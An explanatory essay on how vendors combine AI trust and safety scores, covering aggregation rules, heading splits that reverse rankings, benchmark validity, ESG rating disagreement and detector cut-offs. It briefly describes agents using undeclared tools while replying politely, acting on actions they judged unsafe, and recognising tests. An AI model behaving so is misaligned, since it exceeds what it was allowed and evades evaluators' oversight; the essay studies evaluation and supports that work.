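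leondz also rejected percentages, because "100% sounds like a target is fully secure" and garak can never show that. The score runs from 1.0 to 5.0 with a single decimal place. Hans's 97.56 from Vijil looks rather different by comparison. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* tells users to compare scores only between identical versions and settings, and calls relying on the number instead of the full report a security risk "without exceptions".

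### What vendors publish about weights

NeuralTrust publishes quite a lot about another product, TrustLens, which scores an agent's settings rather than its replies. In NeuralTrust's *Risk & findings*, a failed check counts at full weight, a warning at half and a check with missing data at 30%, and higher totals mean more risk. A setting that would fail therefore adds less than a third as much to the total if the owner never gives the scanner access to it. NeuralTrust also reports the share of checks it could assess, which should alert an attentive reader to missing data.

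Credo AI, which sells governance software, publishes the formula behind its Model Trust Scores. *Introducing Credo AI Labs* (Eisenberg, 2025) explains that a language model rates each benchmark's relevance to the customer's use from 1 to 5, and the rating r becomes a weight of ((r − 1)/4)². A rating of 3 gives a weight of 0.25 and a rating of 4 gives 0.56, so a one-point disagreement here more than doubles the benchmark's influence. Credo fills in missing results with estimates from similar models and adds a confidence score that falls when many results are estimated.

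Collibra lets each customer weight the factors in its trust score, and a factor with a weight of zero is excluded. The same score could therefore measure quite different things at two companies. API Evangelist's profile of Vijil gives no formula for combining Vijil's three dimensions.

### Four rules for combining scores

Let x₁ to xₙ be the dimension scores, between 0 and 1, and let w₁ to wₙ be weights that add up to 1.

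- **Weighted mean:** M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- **Weighted geometric mean:** G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
- **Minimum:** the lowest of x₁ to xₙ
- **Veto:** if a critical score falls below its floor, the system fails or gets a fixed low score; otherwise apply another rule.

A weighted mean lets a good result fully offset a bad one. If a system has a mean of M, its score on a dimension with weight w could be as low as 1 − (1 − M)/w. A mean of 0.90 therefore guarantees at least 0.70 on each of three equally weighted dimensions, but only 0.40 on each of six. Future AGI warns that an overall 0.85 can hide a "catastrophic 0.3 on one component", which by this formula is possible only with at least five equally weighted components.

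With any choice of positive weights, a weighted mean can rank a system that scores 0 on the critical dimension above one that scores higher on it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof. If system A scores 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on everything else, its mean is 1 − w, where w is the critical dimension's weight. If system B scores b on everything, with b greater than 0 but less than 1 − w, its mean is b. A then has the higher mean, even though it scores lower than B on the critical dimension.

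A weak component lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the rules as one component fails. The arithmetic mean is still about 0.68 when that component reaches zero, while the geometric mean falls smoothly towards zero. The paper calls the geometric mean "non-compensatory", which is too strong when no component is close to zero, because high scores can still offset a low one. With equal weights, a system scoring 1, 0.5 and 1 has a geometric mean of 0.79, which is higher than that of a system scoring 0.75 on all three components.

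*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which measures how economically organisations use AI, reports both means. If the two rankings differ a lot, some organisation has a good average only because strong results offset a weak one. A vendor could also report both means with almost no extra work.

Using the minimum as the trust score prevents high scores on some dimensions from offsetting a low score on another. If the minimum is 0.80, every dimension has at least 0.80, which neither mean can guarantee. However, improving dimensions other than the lowest does not raise the trust score, and one unlucky test can determine it. Some tools let the user choose the method. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), for example, describes a dashboard that switches between average and worst-case results for each test item.

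A veto stops high scores from offsetting a low one only when the low score falls below a set floor. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes a framework that takes a weighted sum of ten scores from 0 to 100, but caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower. If security carries a tenth of the weight and the agent scores 100 on everything else, lowering its security score from 30 to 29.9 drops the total from 93 to 30. According to the paper, the default weights still need empirical calibration.

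### AgentTrust's veto

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a harsher veto in AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether agents keep to the abilities they declare. Agents that work with other agents often publish a card listing their skills, but nothing forces them to stick to it. AgentTrust reads the card and writes three kinds of probe. If a weather agent declares only that it looks up current conditions, an in-scope probe might ask for the weather in Paris, a clearly out-of-scope probe might ask it to schedule a meeting, and a near-miss probe might ask how much snow Boston got last winter.

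A language model rates each reply from 0 to 1. AgentTrust then checks the logs to see which tools the agent used. If the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, AgentTrust halves the score for that probe. If the agent answered from memory when it should have looked something up, the probe scores zero. If the agent used an undeclared tool in any probe, its entire trust score becomes zero.

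The veto catches a failure that would score well if the replies were averaged. Suppose the retailer's agent receives an odd request and politely answers that it can only help with orders, but has meanwhile opened the staff payroll. The reply deserves full marks, and the problem appears only in the log.

That also means the veto depends on access. An outside tester who sees only the agent's replies has to score it on those, so the same agent could get a high score from the retailer and a zero from the seller who holds the logs.

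The score also depends heavily on the number of probes. If an agent uses an undeclared tool once in every 1,000 requests, 100 probes have about a 10% chance of catching it, and 3,000 probes have about a 95% chance. More thorough testing therefore tends to lower the score of an unchanged agent. An undeclared look at the clock also lowers the score as much as an undeclared payment. Since a language model decides whether a tool matches a declared skill, one wrong judgement can reduce an agent's score to zero even if it stayed within its declared skills. Red Hat acknowledges that the judging model and the agent may share failure modes, and that agents with dozens of tools are harder to assess.

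### How a new heading reverses a ranking

Suppose the retailer is choosing between two agents. System A scores 0.95 on reliability, 0.60 on security and 0.90 on safety. System B scores 0.80, 0.82 and 0.80. The vendor then splits security into two dimensions, perhaps one for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and one for planted instructions. Each system gets its old security score on both.

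| Rule | A, three headings | B, three headings | A, security split | B, security split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-weight mean | **0.817** | 0.807 | 0.763 | **0.810** |
| Geometric mean | 0.801 | **0.807** | 0.745 | **0.810** |
| Minimum | 0.60 | **0.80** | 0.60 | **0.80** |
| Veto below 0.75, then mean | fails | **0.807** | fails | **0.810** |

A leads on the equal-weight mean with three headings, and B leads with four. No test has changed, and neither has any reply.

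Splitting security into two headings raises its share of the total weight from a third to a half, which moves the lead from A to B. If reliability and safety share the remaining weight equally, A and B tie when security's weight is about 36%, so a one-third weight is just low enough for A to lead. The two new security scores can differ without changing the result, as long as they average 0.60 for A and 0.82 for B. Merging reliability and safety into one heading has exactly the same effect as splitting security, because it also gives security half the weight. Splitting reliability instead of security would widen A's lead, to 0.850 against 0.805.

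A vendor that gives every heading equal weight still implicitly decides how much each test counts by choosing the number of headings. It can prevent the reversal by giving each new security heading a sixth of the weight, which keeps security's total at a third. The example doesn't show that a third is the right weight for security and half is wrong. It also doesn't prove that vendors choose groupings to favour anyone. That would take evidence about motives, such as a vendor comparing its customers' scores under several groupings before picking one.

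Real schemes raise the same question. RiskRubric's new version gives excessive agency its own pillar. If you count limits on an agent's actions as part of security, this raises the weight of security from 25% to 36%. NeuralTrust has separate categories for "sensitive data" and "data privacy", each with a weight of 15 for cloud systems. Together they weigh as much as supply chain, its heaviest category, and nobody outside the company can tell what weight a single merged category would have received.

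Asking experts to set the weights may not solve this. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models people as starting with equal weights within each branch and then adjusting too little. If that model is right, a category split in two will tend to get extra weight. However, *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) criticizes the evidence for this bias, showing that averages over large groups don't establish how any individual behaves.

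The choice and weighting of benchmarks can have a large effect on rankings. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a leaderboard built from six benchmarks, two of which carried almost the same information. Removing one of those two dropped the leading model to fourth place. Across 10,000 random sets of weights for all six benchmarks, the leader changed in 38% of trials and 23 different models came first at least once.

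*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes that similar tests share their weight, so a near-copy adds almost nothing. That would restore A's lead in the example if the two security headings counted as copies. But someone still has to decide how similar two tests are. Jailbreaks and planted instructions are different attacks, even if two particular systems handle them equally well.

Leaving out a heading can also settle a ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025) gives Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Zhipu AI's GLM 4 the same total, 0.64. Claude was ahead on privacy (0.60 to 0.52) and ethics (0.90 to 0.82), and GLM was well ahead on fairness (0.61 to 0.43). Without fairness, which none of the commercial schemes discussed earlier has as a heading, plain averages of the other five put Claude ahead by 0.67 to 0.64. (The published totals can't all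 be plain averages, incidentally. OpenAI's o3 has a total of 0.61, but its six scores average just under 0.60.)

### Preference sampling

If no set of weights is neutral, one option is to ask users for theirs. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) does this with a method developed at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Steinle compares the method to a hiring panel whose members care about different things and each recommend one candidate.

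The user gives each dimension a number. A larger number means the dimension matters more, and larger numbers overall mean the user is more certain. The computer uses these numbers to set up a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to 1, and draws thousands of sets of weights from it. For each set, it calculates every model's weighted mean and gives one vote to the model with the best result. A model's trust score is its share of the votes.

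Steinle applied different user priorities to published results from TrustLLM and DecodingTrust. On both benchmarks, GPT-4 came out best for users who cared most about robustness, and Llama 2 for users who cared most about privacy. With plain averaging, every user would get the same result. Steinle also tested a rule without weights, which discards a model only if another dominates it across the dimensions. This left at least 11 of 21 models on TrustLLM and 7 of 8 on DecodingTrust, so a buyer would still have had to choose among most of the models.

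The resulting score is easy to misread, however. ERNIE came second of 21 models on TrustLLM's plain average but received 0.0% of the votes when Steinle assumed no particular priorities, which means only that some other model won every draw. Open-Assistant came seventeenth but received 9.8%, probably because of its strong fairness results. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise frequent runners-up, and that including GPT-3.5 may have taken votes from GPT-4.

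The grouping problem also affects preference sampling. If the retailer has no particular priorities and enters a 1 for each of the three headings, A gets 59% of the votes and B gets 41%. After the split, entering a 1 for each of the four headings gives A 30% and B 70%. Each vote also comes from a weighted mean, so strong reliability can make up for weak security.

### Whether buyers need a single number

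The best argument for a single score is that the retailer has to choose an agent, and any choice between A and B implies a view of how to weigh reliability against security. Steinle argues that informal comparison becomes extremely difficult beyond three or four conflicting characteristics. A formula at least makes the trade-off explicit, and if its weights are public, the retailer can check and dispute them. garak's developers built their score for people who aren't security experts, and these people will make the decision whether or not they have a score.

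A profile of separate scores with vetoes also supports a decision. In Credo AI's method, which Shattuck (2025) describes in *Which Models Work Best for Your Enterprise AI Use Case*, companies first rule out models that fail essential security, compliance or infrastructure requirements, and only then weigh capability, safety, speed and cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends the same order, using a composite score only to rank systems that already meet the requirements. A summary can also preserve the detail. In NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, the score is a tree of measurements, which a reader can view from the top or follow down any branch.

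The retailer might require a security score of at least 0.75, since the agent can open customer records. A fails and B passes, so the retailer can choose B without deciding how much weight to give reliability. If both had passed, the retailer would still have had to compare them, and a weighted score would have been a reasonable way to do that.

Whether a system meets a floor also depends on how the tests are grouped. B's 0.82 for security could be the average of 0.95 against jailbreaks and 0.69 against planted instructions. B would then pass if both scores fell under one security heading, but fail if each had its own. The retailer should want separate headings for an agent that reads suppliers' web pages all day, since those pages could contain planted instructions.

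## Whether a category measures what its name says

The retailer picked system B because its security score was above 0.75. That choice makes sense only if the tests under the "security" heading measure security, and no rule for combining scores can show whether they do. A weighted mean, for example, can be calculated whatever the tests measure.

Psychologists met the same problem when they began testing for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the property its name refers to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models, treating validity as a matter of how well a score supports a claim about the property. On this view, the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. For example, if an agent refuses 470 of 500 harmful requests, that is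 excellent evidence that it refuses requests like those, but it may be poor evidence that the agent is safe.

Psychologists distinguish many kinds of validity. Four of them matter most to a buyer:

- Coverage (content validity): the test items represent every important part of the property.
- Agreement (convergent validity): other measures of the same property give similar results.
- Separation (discriminant validity): measures of different properties give different results.
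- Prediction (predictive validity): the score tells you something about what happens in use.

Suppose a vendor's "safety" dimension measures only whether a system refuses harmful requests, which is close to how RiskRubric first described its safety pillar. How would that dimension do on each?

### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each paper defined its target, built its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

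About 78% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. They give "harmlessness" as an example of a target without an agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measure similar properties. When comparing models, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than one in ten papers used complete real-world tasks.

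These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. The review covers only conference papers, so it provides no direct evidence about vendors' private tests. Those could be better or worse, but buyers usually have less information for judging them.

### Coverage

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks, defines AI safety as the effort to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems. Refusal tests cover only harms that occur when someone asks for something dangerous and the model supplies it. They miss the case where an agent refunds £4,000 for a £40 kettle, because the customer's request was harmless. They also miss the case where an agent lets a customer record be stolen, because the harmful instruction came from a web page rather than the user.

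The same review divides risk into the probability of a violation and the severity of its consequences. A refusal rate gives some information about probability, at least for the requests the vendor chose. It doesn't measure severity, because it would be the same whether the 30 requests that the agent failed to refuse produced rude poems or working scams.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that refusals are not a good stand-in for the rest of safety, because models that refuse well do not necessarily behave well in other ways. It uses answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Among the 134 models with complete results, a single underlying "safety" trait explained 47% of the variation in scores and fitted the data badly, while three traits explained 77% and fitted well.

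The three traits were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. How readily a model refuses is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will make something up, such as a returns policy.

### Agreement

Some refusal tests give very similar results. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89 in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results, so a buyer could probably substitute one for the other.

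Two other refusal tests were grouped with benchmarks of different qualities, Do-Not-Answer with one of truthfulness and AdvBench with one of contextual harm in health questions. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two of the eight that score replies by looking for particular strings of text, so the third trait may partly reflect a scoring method rather than the models.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence for this suspicion in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then set aside eight because of saturation or formatting problems. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure and checked how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks with the same capability label, such as "knowledge", mostly agreed, but those labelled "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" often had correlations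 near or below zero with others under the same label.

Desai and colleagues then tested what best predicted agreement between benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a scoring format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped scoring formats only by whether a language model was the judge, the effect of sharing a concept disappeared. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

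For agents, the disagreement is easy to see without any statistics. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models, including these four:

| Model | AgentHarm: avoids completing harmful tasks | InjecAgent: resists planted instructions | R-Judge: recognises harmless records as harmless |
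| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, but it obeyed planted instructions in about two-thirds of the InjecAgent tests that produced a valid answer. That would make it a poor choice for an agent that reads suppliers' web pages. Its AgentHarm score may also overstate its safety. The score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a small model can look safe because it lacks the ability to finish the task.

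Wang and colleagues stress that the benchmarks test different behaviours, and that disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. That is fair. The trouble starts when a vendor puts one of them under the heading "safety" and a buyer assumes that another would have given much the same answer. (An earlier comparison of four agent-safety benchmarks on 12 models also found little agreement, according to Wang and colleagues. That comparison, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), concludes that contradictory results are what one should expect from the field's current methods.)

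### Separation

The best-known work on separation is *Safetywashing* (2024). Ren, Basart and colleagues suspected that many safety benchmarks were measuring how capable a model was. If so, a developer could train a bigger model, get higher safety scores and advertise them as progress on safety.

To test this, they combined 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Across 26 chat models, the correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure the same thing. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with the capability score.

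Refusal tests did rather well, because higher scores did not simply reflect greater capability. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlated with capability at between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. The negative correlation was much stronger (−0.81 to −0.88) for tests that reward a model for lacking hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons.

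The models are now old, and a correlation with capability doesn't by itself show that a benchmark is mislabelled. A model that knows more may repeat fewer falsehoods, in which case its score on a truthfulness test should rise too. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can capture a real safety property and still rise with capability. They argue mostly that safety researchers should prioritize problems that won't shrink anyway as models improve. A retailer, by contrast, wants an agent that doesn't invent policies, and doesn't much care whether the improvement came from safety research or a bigger model.

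Later work partly supports Ren and colleagues. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks under the same label. Refusal was again an exception. Wang and colleagues found that even within one benchmark, the relationship with capability can depend on the metric. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Scores that count both kinds of record equally correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but scores for recognising safe records correlated at only 0.16.

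A mislabelled benchmark can leave a category with almost no evidence about the thing it names. Desai and colleagues describe a question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, which tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reads badly. BBQ accuracy was more strongly related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

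General caution confounds refusal scores, as capability confounds other scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse relationship between the two kinds of test. A high refusal score therefore partly measures general reluctance to answer, which the retailer's customers will encounter when they ask how to dispose of a leaking battery.

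In the extreme case, a model can score well without judging anything. R-Judge's headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this score is higher than those of five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A vendor can avoid this problem by reporting refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones side by side.

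### Prediction

For a buyer, the most useful evidence would be a record of how agents with different safety scores performed after deployment. If high scorers leaked less data and caused fewer complaints, the retailer could accept fairly untidy categories.

Wang and colleagues come closest to this, although their outcomes are stand-ins for real harm. One was success on 40 multi-step retail tasks. A composite of two knowledge tests correlated with success at 0.60, and adding any of the three broadly tested safety scores did not detectably improve the prediction. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62, so it may have missed useful relationships. A safety score also needn't predict task success.

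A second outcome was resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks. AgentHarm did have a strong relationship with this outcome after adjusting for knowledge (0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the result is better evidence that the tests agree than that AgentHarm predicts a different kind of behavior.

Small samples have already misled people here, including Wang and colleagues. They saw a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge when they compared seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

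A test of what an agent says about danger may also give the retailer little information about what the agent will do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes that in several independent benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and then did it anyway. The problem is worse when models recognise that they are being tested.

### How ESG raters disagree

Investors have faced a similar problem for longer with the ESG ratings they use to decide where to put money. These ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct. Several agencies sell them, and the agencies often disagree about the same company.

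*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The agencies agreed no more closely on the separate parts of the rating, where the average correlation was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores. A company could be in one agency's top 10% and below average for another. By contrast, credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

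Berg and colleagues distinguish three reasons why two agencies might disagree. They may differ in scope, as when one counts lobbying and the other ignores it. They may differ in measurement, as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits from workers. They may also differ in weight, which is how much each thing counts in the total.

The agencies organise their data in incompatible ways, so Berg and colleagues first built their own taxonomy. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and supply chain, and interviewed the agencies where descriptions were unclear. For each agency, they averaged the indicators in each category to get a score, then used regression to estimate the category weights that best reproduced the agency's published ratings. This simple model explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings.

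With category scores C and weights w for two agencies, a and b, they could split the difference between the two ratings of a company:

- Scope = Σ wₐCₐ over the categories that only a uses, minus Σ w_bC_b over those that only b uses
- Measurement = Σ w*(Cₐ − C_b) over the shared categories, where w* is a single set of weights fitted to both agencies
- Weight = whatever difference remains

Averaged over all 15 pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%, but the shares varied widely from pair to pair. Measurement accounted for 79% of the disagreement between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv. Scope was the largest part for every pair that included MSCI, probably in part because MSCI had a group of indicators that no other agency had.

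The agencies' scores did not match closely even on facts anyone can look up, such as whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the company and the category.

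The split between scope and measurement depends on the taxonomy. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope, because the agencies shared none. With very broad categories, much of it would have counted as measurement instead. Repeating the analysis with an independent list of 26 categories gave consistent results, which is reassuring, but the exact percentages still depend on the categories used.

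The agencies could remove differences in weight by agreeing on a formula, but that would reduce their disagreement very little. They could remove differences in scope by rating companies only on shared categories, but most of the disagreement would remain. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) nevertheless oppose standardising the ratings, because it "would set in stone an imperfect measure" and discourage better ones. They also think the ratings contain some real information, particularly about stock returns. In a summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects the disagreement to persist, because ESG conduct has no single measurable outcome that could show which agency is right.

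### What the same analysis would need for AI

To repeat this with AI trust scores, researchers would need several vendors to test the same systems, with the same versions and connected tools. They would need results for each family of probes, because an overall "safety" score can't show whether two vendors tested different things or tested the same thing differently. They would also need a common taxonomy for those results, which could be hard. McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed methods for evaluating trustworthy AI in *Ethical AI Governance* and found that the criteria were inconsistent even between similar methods in similar industries.

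Researchers would also need many systems. Berg and colleagues had about 14 companies for every category, whereas Desai and colleagues had 53 models for 48 benchmarks. Where a scheme publishes its weights, as RiskRubric does for its pillars, researchers could skip estimating them and use fewer systems.

AI evaluations would be easier to compare than company ratings in one respect, because a researcher can save an agent's replies and give the same replies to every vendor's detector, whereas nobody can rerun a company's year for another agency to judge. Researchers could then study the choice of probes separately from the judgement of replies. They could also test whether using one language model as the judge under every heading produces a rater effect.

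Desai et al. and Wang et al. have done part of this work for academic benchmarks, but neither team compares vendors' trust scores or divides disagreement into scope, measurement and weight. Their results suggest that measurement would matter a great deal, because benchmarks with the same label disagree and the scoring format has a large effect. Scope would probably matter too, because many schemes have no heading for fairness. It would be a mistake to borrow the 56%, 38% and 6% figures.

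If measurement turns out to dominate, agreeing on headings and weights would help buyers less than it seems. In the earlier example, splitting a heading reversed the order of two closely matched systems. But two vendors with identical headings and weights could still rank those systems differently if one counts a polite half-refusal as a failure and the other doesn't.

### The vehicle inspection objection

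A defender of trust scores could say that this asks too much. A car inspection is useful even though it checks brakes, tyres, lights and exhaust rather than a hidden quality called roadworthiness. Nobody expects cars with good brakes to have good headlights. Desai and colleagues give a medical example, the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate.

This is a good objection to some of the evidence above. If "safety" is a checklist, weak correlations between its items are not a flaw, and neither is the finding that three traits fit better than one. Desai and colleagues say they don't treat low agreement between safety benchmarks as proof of bad design.

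But a checklist needs more complete coverage than a set of items that all reflect the same underlying trait. Leaving out one of those items does little harm, because the others carry much the same information. When a checklist's items are independent, the others can't make up for a missing one. A vehicle inspection that skips the brakes provides no information about them, even if the headlights pass. The comparison with a vehicle inspection therefore doesn't justify a "safety" dimension made of refusals unless that dimension also covers the other things that make an agent unsafe.

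The defence works when the reader sees the list. Suppose the retailer's report states that the agent refused 470 of 500 harmful requests and that nobody tested refunds or planted instructions. The retailer can then see what is missing and spend its week of testing there, without needing a theory of safety.

A category name is not enough when the reader sees only "Safety: 94". A retailer will fill in its own meaning of safety, which probably includes refunds. Most drivers never read the list of checks in a car inspection either, but that list is the same for every car of the same kind, and they can look it up. Two vendors' "safety" scores may not share a single item.

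Published evaluations often list some of what was tested but leave out what a reader needs to interpret it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed different kinds of information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, and the reports came from AI developers and specialist evaluators rather than vendors selling trust scores.

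Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite property separately. An even easier fix would be for the vendor to rename the heading. The tests can support the claim "Refuses harmful requests: 94%", and a retailer worried about £4,000 kettles would see straight away that it needs another test.

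## Who sets the pass mark

The retailer made up the security limit of 0.75 that it used to choose system B. A limit of 0.70 or 0.80 would have been just as easy to defend, and at 0.85 neither system would have passed.

People in the field would call 0.75 a threshold, but they use the same word for two other things:

- A detector cut-off applies to a single reply. A detector counts the reply as a failure if its score is at or above the cut-off.
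- A pass mark applies to a whole system. The system must reach it before someone will approve, grade or certify it. The retailer's 0.75 is a pass mark.
- A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, or to the risk it poses. A model that reaches it gets extra safeguards or extra scrutiny, so its developer may prefer to stay below it.

### The cut-off for a single reply

The people who write the testing software usually set the detector cut-off. In garak, for example, the default is 0.5, and the documentation doesn't explain why.

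A cut-off of 0.5 looks neutral because it is halfway between 0 and 1, but it is neutral only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a detector's score s is the true probability that a reply is a failure. A false alarm costs a, and a missed failure costs b. Flagging the reply then has the lower expected cost whenever

s ≥ a / (a + b)

If a and b are equal, the right cut-off is 0.5. If missing a leaked customer record is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 0.1. (Detector scores need not be true probabilities, which makes 0.5 even harder to justify.)

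*AILuminate* (2025) describes a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, in which a panel of language models judges each reply. The panel's threshold can be adjusted to pass fewer unsafe replies at the expense of flagging more safe ones, or the reverse. The developers tried above all to avoid passing unsafe replies, and deliberately accepted many false alarms in return. They reasoned that most of the models they test have had safety training, so unsafe replies are rare and the judges must not miss them. That makes sense for a safety benchmark, but a retailer that used the same setting to block live emails would probably soon switch it off because of the false alarms.

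### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Since every cut-off produces some mistakes, the share of replies that a detector flags is not the agent's failure rate. Suppose a detector flags 6% of the agent's replies. Earlier checks by hand showed that it flags 80% of real failures (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of good replies alone (its specificity). The flagged replies are the failures it caught plus the good replies it flagged by mistake:

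f = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Here f is the flagged share, θ is the true failure rate, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. Solving for θ gives

θ = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 1.3%

Out of 1,000 replies, this detector flags 60. Only about 11 of those are real failures, and the other 49 or so are false alarms. It also misses about three failures.

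The statisticians Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers, and notes that the bias can go in either direction. With the detector above, the flagged share overstates the failure rate of agents that truly fail less than 20% of the time and understates it for agents that fail more often.

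An agent that never failed would still have 5% of its replies flagged, so if a buyer set the pass mark at no more than 3% flagged, no agent could be expected to pass.

The corrected estimate also has a wide margin of error. Suppose the 6% comes from 1,000 replies, and the vendor measured the detector's accuracy on 200 failures and 200 good replies. The formula Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 5.4%. If the buyer instead set a pass mark of 3% for true failures, it could not tell from this evidence whether the agent had met it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the detector's specificity, so the vendor should do most of any extra hand-checking on good replies.

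*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small, meaning the detector is barely better than guessing. It also notes that reusing one set of accuracy figures for several models assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on all of them. A vendor that measures its detector once and applies the result to every customer's agent makes the same assumption.

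The correction can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, tested on a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. If the gate flags nothing, its measured sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the correction formula gives zero divided by zero, which is consistent with any true failure rate.

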